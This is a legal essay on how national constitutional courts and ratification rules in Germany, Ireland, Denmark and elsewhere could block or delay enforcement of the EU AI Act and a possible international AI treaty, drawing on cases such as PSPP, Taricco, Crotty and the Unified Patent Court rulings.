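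A company's complaint would probably take longer because, unlike the PSPP complainants, the company must go through the ordinary courts before it reaches Karlsruhe. TWD filed its first lawsuit in April 1987, and its case had reached only the second level of the German courts when the answer came from Luxembourg in March 1994. The oldest patent complaint had been pending for about 12 years when the Constitutional Court rejected it in November 2022. If the Cologne start-up lost its sales licence in 2028, a constitutional judgment in the mid-2030s would be a reasonable guess.

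A complainant who needed a timely result would have to ask the Constitutional Court for a temporary injunction. The court can act quickly. In the dispute over the EU's pandemic recovery fund, it stopped the German president from signing the approval law in March 2021 and lifted the block less than a month later. The judges weigh the harm of granting an injunction if the complaint later fails against the harm of refusing one if it succeeds. An injunction would be hard to win in an AI safety case, because wrongly granting it could keep a dangerous model in use, while wrongly refusing it would usually mean that a company lost some sales.

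## What would change if a court refused?

A constitutional court can give orders only to the authorities of its own country. If one refused to follow an AI rule, the rule would stay in force in the other 26 member states, and the EU institutions would still treat it as binding in that court's country.

Under the PSPP judgment (German Federal Constitutional Court, 2020), German authorities and courts may not help carry out an EU act that is ultra vires, meaning beyond the EU's powers. The government and the Bundestag must also respond to such an act. They can give the EU the power it lacked, which would normally take a treaty amendment, or press the EU to repeal the act. While the act has effects in Germany, they must limit those effects as far as they can.

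Riedl argues that a refusal leaves *Foto-Frost* intact, because the act becomes inapplicable in one country without being annulled. That is accurate for the other states. But for a German company that wants to escape a rule, inapplicability has almost the same effect as annulment if only German officials enforce the rule against it.

The practical effect of a refusal depends on how much the EU needs that country's officials. The ECB relied on the Bundesbank to buy German bonds. The Commission evaluates frontier models itself but leaves most hiring software to national regulators.

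### An access order that Germany does not recognise

Suppose a Californian developer uses a new model only internally and runs it partly on servers in Frankfurt. The Commission demands access to the weights under Article 92 of the AI Act, and the Court of Justice upholds the demand. German voters complain to the Constitutional Court, which holds that the EU has no power over a model that nobody can buy.

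The order would remain valid, because only the EU courts can annul it. The Commission could still carry it out, since its evaluators could examine the model remotely without help from German officials. Germany's representative on the AI Board would presumably have to oppose the evaluation or stay away, but the Board has no veto.

If the developer refused access, the Commission could fine it. The developer could challenge the fine in the General Court, but the German judgment would not help it. The General Court rejected the same kind of argument when Poland relied on its own tribunal's rulings to dispute EU penalties.

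German officials could not help collect the fine. But the developer would still owe the money, and the Commission could collect it in any other member state where the developer had assets. For example, French bailiffs could seize what customers in France owed the company. The refusal would prevent collection only if all the developer's European assets were in Germany, which is true of few companies that sell throughout the EU.

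The developer's simplest choice would be to grant access anyway. The German judgment would stop German officials from enforcing the order, but it would not forbid the company to obey. However, the model's logs might contain a German customer's confidential data. The developer would normally defend disclosing that data by citing its legal duty to the Commission, but a German court could no longer accept that defence.

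If the developer refused to comply, it would risk the fine and perhaps a later Commission order keeping the model off the EU market. That order would be a separate decision about a product for sale, so the earlier German judgment would not cover it.

The judgment would probably help the developer most in negotiations. The Commission might settle for less intrusive tests, or wait until the developer put the model on sale, when the objection would disappear. Waiting would weaken safety, because early access is meant to reveal dangerous capabilities before release.

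### A duty that the German regulator may not enforce

From December 2027, high-risk systems such as hiring software must allow a person to oversee them and override their results. Suppose the Constitutional Court holds that the EU had no power to impose this duty and that the Bundesnetzagentur may not enforce it. A start-up in Cologne then sells a program that rejects applicants automatically and gives recruiters no way to reverse the result.

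No authority approves hiring software before it goes on sale. The provider assesses its own product, signs a declaration that it meets the Act's requirements and attaches the CE mark, the sign of compliance on products sold in the EU. A company in Lyon could subscribe to the Cologne software on the day of its release. The start-up's declaration would be false, but the German authority, which is best placed to check it, could not enforce this duty.

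France could act without waiting for Germany. Under Article 79, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), any national authority with good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If French officials found a breach, they would order the start-up to correct or withdraw the software. If the start-up did nothing, they would ban the software in France and notify the Commission and the other states. Article 80 leads to the same result if a provider has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk.

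The other states and the Commission can object to France's ban. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified, and authorities in the other states must restrict the software too. If somebody objects, the Commission decides under the safeguard procedure described in the European Commission's *Article 81*. If it finds the ban justified, every state must restrict the software; otherwise, France must lift the ban.

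| Step | Most breaches | Prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects or withdraws the system | Within 15 working days at most | Same |
| Another state or the Commission objects | Within 3 months of the notification | Within 30 days |
| Commission decides, if there is an objection | Within 6 months of the notification | Within 60 days |

France could therefore protect its own market within weeks of finding the problem, and the rest of the EU could follow in about six months. In Germany, EU law would require the Bundesnetzagentur to act, but the Constitutional Court would have forbidden it from doing so. The agency would obey the Constitutional Court, so the software would stay on sale only in Germany.

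The procedure works only after somebody notices the problem, and an authority in Lisbon or Riga may never have heard of a small start-up in Cologne. France could fine the start-up for its French sales, but collecting the money would usually require German help. A French authority could also do little for a woman from Strasbourg who applied for a job across the Rhine in Kehl with a German employer that used the software. EU data protection law would still give her some protection, because it restricts important decisions that computers make alone, and the judgment would not affect that law.

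Most German providers would probably go on meeting the duty, because they would lose access to 26 other markets if they ignored it. Companies with customers only in Germany would have more to gain from a refusal.

The Bundestag could close the gap by writing the same duty into German law and letting the Bundesnetzagentur enforce it. If the EU lacked the power to impose the duty, Germany must have kept that power. EU law does not normally let states copy a regulation into national statutes, but the Commission would have little reason to complain. A German statute would not work if the judges had found that the duty violated a fundamental right, because statutes must respect those rights too.

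### How the EU could respond

Three days after the PSPP judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated in its *Statement Following The Judgment Of The German Constitutional Court* (2020) that it alone may rule that an EU institution's act is contrary to EU law. The European Commission said that the final word on EU law "is always spoken in Luxembourg." But the Commission took more than a year to open infringement proceedings, and it closed them six months later in return for assurances.

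The Commission would have a stronger legal case after another refusal because of the December 2025 judgment against Poland. But infringement actions are slow. The Polish judgment came more than four years after the tribunal's first refusal, and the Commission can usually ask for a fine only if the state then fails to comply. A government also cannot overrule its constitutional court. Germany could pass its own statute in the hiring case, which might satisfy the Commission, but it could offer little except promises in the case of the unreleased model.

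The Commission could complain more narrowly that the national court should have asked the Court of Justice a second time. A French tax dispute is the precedent. France had taxed dividends from foreign subsidiaries more heavily than those from French ones. After the Court of Justice found this unlawful in a case brought by the hotel group Accor, the Conseil d'État set conditions for refunds. Companies that could not get their money back complained to the Commission, which sued France, as Wolters Kluwer's *Judicial Infringements at the Court of Justice* recounts.

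In *Commission v France* (C-416/17), decided on 4 October 2018, the Court of Justice held that the Conseil d'État should have made a second reference. According to *A Dialogue of Unequals* (2019), this was the first time it found an infringement because a court of last instance had failed to refer a question. ClientEarth's *Court of Justice of the EU condemns French court* explains that the duty to refer arises where a question of interpretation leaves room for reasonable doubt. Giegerich (2021) notes that the German judges did not even consider a second reference in the PSPP case. They could hardly claim to have had no doubts about the Court of Justice's answer, since they called it incomprehensible.

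The legal scholars Joseph Weiler and Daniel Sarmiento recommended this approach in *The EU Judiciary After Weiss* (Verfassungsblog, 2020). They wanted the Commission to sue only over the finding that *Weiss* was ultra vires, not over monetary policy, and to make the failure to send a second reference a prominent part of the case. They warned that doing nothing would suggest that the EU had one law for powerful states and another for weak ones.

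Under *Köbler* (2003), individuals can claim damages from a state whose highest courts break EU law. Gerhard Köbler, a professor in Innsbruck, wanted his years of teaching in other member states to count towards a long-service bonus that Austria paid only for years at Austrian universities. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court withdrew a question it had sent to the Court of Justice and ruled against him. The Court of Justice held that a state must pay damages if the EU rule gives individuals rights, the court's breach is manifest and it directly caused the loss. Köbler lost because the Austrian court's breach was not manifest.

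Suppose the Cologne software rejected a qualified applicant in Hamburg and she sued the German state. The breach would be fairly easy to establish, because under *Köbler* manifest disregard of the Court of Justice's case law is serious enough for state liability. She would also have to show that the oversight duty gives her a personal right, and that she would probably have got the job if a person had checked the result. She would probably lose, because the Constitutional Court's ruling would bind the German court hearing her claim. The Danish workers who won compensation after *Ajos* had an easier argument, because they blamed a ministry for changing the law too late and did not have to accuse the Supreme Court of an error.

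### The effect of a threat

A constitutional court can change EU law without refusing to apply it. The clearest example is the Italian dispute over time limits for prosecuting VAT fraud. Prosecutors accused Ivo Taricco and others of evading millions of euros in VAT, but the case was likely to expire before a final judgment because Italian law limited how far the time for prosecution could be extended. In *Taricco* (2015), the Court of Justice told Italian judges to disregard such limits if they let serious VAT fraud go unpunished in a significant number of cases. VAT revenue helps fund the EU, and the treaties require states to deter fraud against its budget.

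The Italian Constitutional Court saw a violation of the principle that nobody may be punished under a rule that was unclear or did not exist at the time of the act. Many countries treat time limits as procedure, but Italy treats them as part of the criminal law itself, so the principle covers them there. In January 2017 the court asked the Court of Justice whether *Taricco* required Italian judges to disregard those limits, and made clear that it might refuse if the answer was yes.

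Some ten months later, in *M.A.S.* (2017), the Court of Justice repeated the duty but added an exception. Judges need not disregard the time limits if doing so would make the criminal law too imprecise or apply harsher rules to past acts. The Italian court then ruled in 2018 that Italian judges could not apply the *Taricco* rule at all.

Riedl reads *M.A.S.* as a sign that the Court of Justice accepts national constitutional limits in practice, whatever it holds in theory. But the Court conceded little. The EU had not harmonised the time limits when the alleged fraud took place, and its own Charter of Fundamental Rights contains the principle that the Italian judges were defending. The Court could therefore give way without admitting that the EU had exceeded its powers.

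The Court of Justice was much less flexible in *Melloni* (2013), where the EU had already set a common standard. Spain's Constitutional Court wanted to allow the surrender of an Italian convicted in his absence only if he had a chance of a retrial. EU legislation did not allow that condition, and the Court of Justice refused to let Spain add it. The Spanish court then lowered its standard.

A dispute over the AI Act would look more like *Melloni*, because the Act harmonises most of the rules it covers. A concession is most likely where the text is unclear, as it is on unreleased models. The Court of Justice might decide that the Act does not cover those models, partly to avoid a conflict with the German court. That interpretation would apply in all 27 member states, while a refusal would affect only German officials. The threat of refusal could therefore weaken the safety rules more than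 a refusal would. The threat's influence would also be harder to detect, since the judges would not have to mention it.

### Restraint or delay?

Supporters of national review see this influence as its main benefit. Riedl compares the PSPP judgment with the German court's 1974 ruling on fundamental rights. Lawyers criticised that ruling at first, but it helped improve the protection of those rights in EU law. He expects the Court of Justice to examine the limits of EU power more carefully if it knows that other courts are watching. He also argues that states will give the EU new powers more readily if they trust it to respect the limits.

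Some critics of the PSPP judgment accept part of this diagnosis. Weiler and Sarmiento call the judgment unfortunate, but they also write that the Court of Justice has "one blind spot": when in doubt, it finds that the EU has the power.

Their main objection to the German approach is that if every constitutional court followed it, the EU would cease to be an integrated legal area and the single market would suffer badly. Riedl accepts that courts in different countries may reach opposite conclusions about the same EU act, and treats this as a tolerable exception. But it would be costly for a company selling hiring software, which would have to find out which duties applied in each country. Poland's tribunal also showed how easily a court can copy the German approach without its safeguards.

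A complaint to a constitutional court does not suspend a Commission order, so any delay to safety action would come mostly from officials being cautious. The small unit that evaluates models might avoid a legal dispute over internal models and spend its time on products already on sale, where the legal basis is secure. Some caution would be good if the Commission were going beyond the Act, but it would leave internal models unexamined for longer.

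The argument for national courts restraining the EU is strongest where the EU courts have had a chance to enforce a limit and have not taken it seriously. The EU courts have hardly begun to interpret the AI Act and have not yet ruled on whether it covers unreleased models, so a national court that threatened refusal now would be reacting to a failure that has not happened.

### Could a different procedure settle these disputes?

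Weiler and Sarmiento propose a special chamber of the Court of Justice to hear appeals on the limits of EU power. Seven of its 13 judges would come from the Court of Justice and six from national constitutional or supreme courts in rotation. A national top court, government or parliament could appeal within a year of the Court's ruling. In the first version of the plan, upholding an EU act would take at least eight votes, so the seven Court of Justice judges could not uphold one alone. The chamber could annul an act for a serious breach of the principle of conferral.

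A national court could still ignore the chamber, but Weiler and Sarmiento argue in *The Comeback of the Mixed Chamber* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that defying a panel that included judges from other constitutional courts would be harder to justify. A group of French and German experts proposed a similar chamber that year, but without the power to make binding rulings. Weiler and Sarmiento think removing that power would turn judges into mediators. The German law professor Christian Calliess, commenting on their article, prefers the non-binding version because he sees no guarantee that national courts would accept binding rulings, especially on identity. A 2020 Verfassungsblog article proposes letting the chamber decide identity disputes as well.

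For AI rules, the binding chamber would pose a larger risk than national refusals do. A national refusal disables a rule in one country, but if the chamber annulled a duty on frontier models, it would end that duty throughout the EU. The plan also gives a seat to the president of the court that brings the appeal, so a president improperly installed by a government could help decide the case. Creating the chamber would require a treaty amendment, which every member state would have to ratify.

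A second reference needs no amendment, and after *Commission v France* it is often a legal duty. If it took as long as *M.A.S.*, it would add most of a year to a case that might already last five years. In a comment on the 2020 proposal, Burkhard Hess, a specialist in court procedure, suggested that the Court of Justice should give its first answer in a small chamber and keep its Grand Chamber, the larger panel that decided *Weiss*, for reviewing answers that met with strong criticism. Different or additional judges would then give the second answer, so the national court would not just be asking the same judges to change their minds.

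A second reference still depends partly on the threat of refusal. Weiler and Sarmiento, who praise the Italian court for asking again, concede that it was also "carrying a big stick". If the court had promised to accept any answer, the Court of Justice would have had less reason to reconsider.

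## Would an AI treaty face a stronger veto?

The AI Act applies to developers that do business in the EU. No EU regulation could give an international body the power to inspect laboratories or stop training runs in California or Beijing. States would have to create such a body by treaty. Each state that signed would then have to ratify the treaty, which means formally accepting it as binding.

Constitutional courts are in a stronger position to block an AI treaty than the AI Act. A court that refuses to apply an EU regulation contradicts the Court of Justice and puts its country in breach of EU law. Stopping a treaty's ratification usually causes neither problem, because the country has not yet accepted the treaty's duties.

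Courts also have good reason to act early. Once a government has ratified, the treaty binds the country under international law even if parliament approved it unconstitutionally. In its *Order of 23 June 2021* (2021), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court warned that the country could then owe duties it could not perform without violating the Basic Law. The court therefore accepts complaints as soon as parliament has finished with the approval statute, before the federal president signs it. Judge Brian Walsh gave the same reason in a judgment of the Supreme Court of Ireland (1987), writing that a state that skips a necessary referendum "cannot afterwards be heard to plead that it is not bound".

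### Ireland and the Single European Act

In 1986 the 12 members of the European Economic Community agreed the Single European Act, a treaty that extended majority voting and set up cooperation on foreign policy. The Irish government planned to ratify it with parliament's approval alone. Irish voters had authorised membership of the Community in a 1972 referendum, because only a referendum can amend the Irish constitution. Raymond Crotty, an agricultural economist, argued that changes to the Community's treaties needed their consent too. On Christmas Eve 1986 he won an injunction against ratification (Cahill 2023, *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland*).

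On 9 April 1987 the Supreme Court ruled separately on two parts of the treaty. All five judges accepted the part that amended the Community's treaties, including six moves from unanimity to majority voting. They reasoned that voters had agreed to join a developing organisation, so the government could accept amendments that did not alter the organisation's "essential scope or objectives".

Three of the five judges held that the part on foreign policy needed a referendum. That part obliged governments to consult each other, take account of each other's positions and avoid obstructing a consensus. Chief Justice Thomas Finlay, dissenting, saw only a duty to listen and consult, which gave no other state a veto over Irish policy. Walsh answered that sovereignty is the right to say yes or no, and that the treaty materially qualified this right. In his view, the government held its power over foreign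 relations from the constitution and could not give part of it up by treaty.

Ireland scheduled the referendum for 26 May (Hansard's *HL Deb 29 April 1987 vol 486 cc1597-8WA* (1987)), and voters approved the treaty. It took effect on 1 July, six months late, because all 12 signatories had to ratify it and one citizen's lawsuit had delayed Ireland. Later Irish referendums caused longer delays. Voters rejected the Treaty of Nice in 2001 and the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, and approved each in a second vote after further negotiations.

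The Irish court has since applied *Crotty* unevenly. In *Pringle* (2012) it let the government ratify the eurozone's rescue fund without a referendum, by six votes to one. In *Costello* (2022) it blocked the EU's trade agreement with Canada by four votes to three, according to the court's summary of the judgment, *Costello -v- The Government of Ireland, Ireland and the Attorney General* (Hogan, 2022). The agreement lets foreign investors win compensation from an international tribunal. The law firm Debevoise (2022) explains that six of the seven judges thought Ireland could avoid a referendum by changing its arbitration law so that Irish courts could supervise the tribunal's awards before enforcing them. But Doyle, in *Costello versus Government of Ireland*, thinks the judgment left ratification "a near insoluble conundrum".

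### Denmark and the patent court

In February 2013 most EU states signed an agreement to create the Unified Patent Court, a common court for patent disputes. Its judgments would take effect directly in each participating country. Denmark had to decide whether this called for the five-sixths majority or referendum under section 20 of its constitution.

The Danish justice ministry's *Notat om hvorvidt dansk tilslutning til aftale om en fælles europæisk patentdomstol* (2013) bases its test on whom a body's decisions bind. If they bind only states, a simple majority under section 19 is enough to join, even if the other members can outvote Denmark. This was enough to accept the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which bind Denmark as a state. Joining a body that can bind citizens and companies directly requires the section 20 procedure. The patent court clearly could bind them, since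 it would settle disputes between private parties, order them to produce evidence and order inspections of their property.

The note also records why Denmark adopted section 20 in 1953. One of the drafters' examples was a United Nations proposal for international control of atomic energy. The clause was written partly with international control of a dangerous technology in mind, so it suits an AI inspectorate unusually well.

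The Danish government introduced its bill in October 2013. The Danish People's Party and the Red-Green Alliance together had enough seats to prevent a five-sixths majority (Bristows (2014), *Danish referendum paves way for ratification*), and the bill fell short in April 2014. In the referendum on 25 May, 62.5% of valid votes were in favour, on a turnout of 55.85% (Vestager (2014), *Resultatet af folkeafstemningen den 25. maj 2014*), and Denmark ratified in June. The rules favour approval, because a No succeeds only if it wins a majority of votes that also amounts to 30% of the electorate, and only about 20% voted No.

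### Germany and the patent court

Ratifying the same agreement was much harder in Germany. The Bundestag approved it unanimously in March 2017, but only about 35 members were present. A voter lodged a constitutional complaint, and the federal president agreed to withhold his signature until the court had ruled. On 13 February 2020 the Second Senate declared the approval void by five votes to three.

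The Federal Constitutional Court's *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court is void* (2020) holds that a treaty that supplements EU law, or has other close ties to it, falls under Article 23 of the Basic Law, as changes to the EU treaties do. If the treaty also alters the Basic Law in substance, it needs the votes of two-thirds of all members of the Bundestag. The patent court agreement needed that majority because the Basic Law gives judicial power to German courts and the agreement moved some of it elsewhere. Any voter could challenge the approval in court, since a parliament that gives powers away cannot easily get them back.

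The three dissenting judges objected that the majority had stretched the right to vote to cover a procedural mistake. They predicted that the Bundestag would now seek a two-thirds majority for almost every EU-related treaty as a precaution, although they thought narrow majorities should be able to decide on such treaties.

On 26 November 2020, 570 of the Bundestag's 709 members voted for the UPC ratification bill (Bristows (2020), *German parliament passes bill required for UPC ratification*), and the Bundesrat approved it unanimously on 18 December (Klos (2020), *German parliament clears way for the UPC*). Two new sets of complaints then stopped the process again, because the president once more waited for the court.

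On 23 June 2021 the judges refused to issue an injunction because they found the complaints inadmissible. One complainant objected that the patent judges would serve renewable six-year terms, but he did not show how this harmed democracy, the only principle that gives a voter standing. Another complainant, a company that programs artificial intelligence, argued that it might one day have a dispute before the patent court, but the judges found this too vague.

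Germany completed its ratification on 17 February 2023, and the court opened on 1 June, according to the Unified Patent Court (2023). The complainants did not cause the last part of that wait, since the court had only just confirmed that it was ready to open. According to a Bundestag briefing, the agreement could not start without the three countries with the most patents, including Germany. Poor attendance at one vote in Berlin therefore delayed the new court for every country that had signed.

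| Treaty | Obstacle | Delay it caused | How the state overcame it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single European Act, Ireland | Injunction and 3–2 ruling | About six months | Referendum, May 1987 |
| Patent court, Denmark | No five-sixths majority | About two months | Referendum, May 2014 |
| Patent court, Germany | Too few votes, then new complaints | Over four years | New vote by 570 members, and a court order in 2021 |

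### A treaty without inspectors

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. States that join must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more choice about how to deal with private companies, and they may exempt national security.

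The convention creates no inspectors. Each state chooses its own supervisors and reports to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations but cannot demand a model's weights or fine its developer. Under the Danish ministry's test this would be an ordinary treaty, and it gives little basis for a challenge under *Crotty* or the German patent ruling.

The EU signed in its own name, which suggests a way to avoid national ratification. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the EU may conclude a treaty that could affect its own common rules, and the AI Act contains many such rules. If the EU alone joins, national parliaments have no separate treaty to approve. But the EU can accept only obligations that its own powers cover, and those powers are weakest over models that nobody sells. A treaty about halting training runs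 would probably need the member states as well. Even an EU-only treaty could come before the German court, because voters can challenge how their government votes in the Council, as they did over the trade agreement with Canada.

### A body that gives orders

In 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict their release. No such authority exists. If a treaty created one that could demand access to a model's weights or halt its training, what each country would need in order to join would depend mostly on who received the authority's orders.

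| Power of the treaty body | Germany | Denmark | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect reports and make recommendations | Ordinary majority | Simple majority | No referendum |
| Give orders to states, which carry them out | Probably an ordinary majority | Simple majority | Uncertain |
| Give orders to companies | Two-thirds if closely tied to EU law, otherwise probably an ordinary majority | Five-sixths, or a simple majority and a referendum | Almost certainly a referendum |

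A worldwide AI authority with the power to give orders to companies could need fewer votes in the German parliament than a European one. The patent agreement looked like an addition to EU law because it was open only to EU states and replaced a procedure in the EU treaties. An AI treaty that included the United States and China would look much less like one. It might fall under Article 24 of the Basic Law, which lets the Bundestag transfer powers to international organisations by ordinary statute.

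A complainant would reply that the authority was taking over work the AI Act gives to the Commission, and a cautious government would seek a two-thirds majority anyway. That majority is harder to get than it was in 2020. In the Bundestag elected in February 2025, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together have 413 of 630 seats, seven short of two-thirds, so they would need votes from the Left or from Alternative for Germany.

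Irish law on orders to states is uncertain because of *Crotty*. The Danish test is whom an order binds, but the Irish judges considered whether the state had given up its freedom to decide, and they found that a duty to consult on foreign policy went too far. *Pringle* suggests that today's court would more readily accept a narrow, technical commitment, but a government would be taking a risk by relying on that.

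### Choices that lower the risk

A treaty would be easiest to approve if national authorities carried out its orders. If the treaty body told Denmark to halt a training run in Copenhagen and a Danish regulator then issued the order under Danish law, a simple majority could approve the treaty. But a government could then delay its order until the training run had finished.

The treaty would also have to define its powers precisely. A right to order "any measure necessary for safety" would probably fail Denmark's requirement that powers have specified limits. In Germany, it would come close to what the 2021 order calls a blanket authorisation without safeguards, which is one of the few things a voter can challenge in court. A power to pause training runs above a stated size for a stated number of weeks would be much safer legally.

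But such figures go out of date, as the AI Act's computing threshold has. If the body could change its own threshold freely, a complainant could argue that it was deciding the extent of its own powers, which neither the German nor the Danish constitution allows. As a compromise, the patent agreement lets its Administrative Committee make certain amendments but gives any state 12 months to declare that it will not be bound. If one does, the states must hold a conference. Twelve months is a long time in AI, so an AI treaty could instead let the body move the threshold within a fixed range and send larger changes back to the states.

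Germany could let the body act directly on developers only if an independent court could review the body's orders in good time. The judges would not need the same job security as German judges, since Germany's constitutional court accepted in its 2021 order that renewable terms are common at international courts. If an order stopped a company's training run, the review would have to come within days or weeks.

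*Costello* suggests a further safeguard, letting national courts check an order before anyone enforces it. This could make a treaty easier to ratify by sparing Ireland a referendum. But it would also give judges in every country a regular opportunity to refuse enforcement, which could make the treaty less effective.

The rule on when the treaty takes effect may matter as much as its contents. If every signatory had to ratify first, a lost referendum in Ireland could prevent inspections of American and Chinese laboratories. If the treaty needed only the countries where developers train frontier models, plus a modest number of others, an Irish No would keep only Ireland out. That would still be awkward, because several American developers run their European business from Dublin.

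Governments that want to move quickly sometimes apply a treaty provisionally before it is fully in force. This would not necessarily avoid the vote. The German bill of 2020 had to cover the patent agreement's protocol on provisional application as well as the agreement itself.
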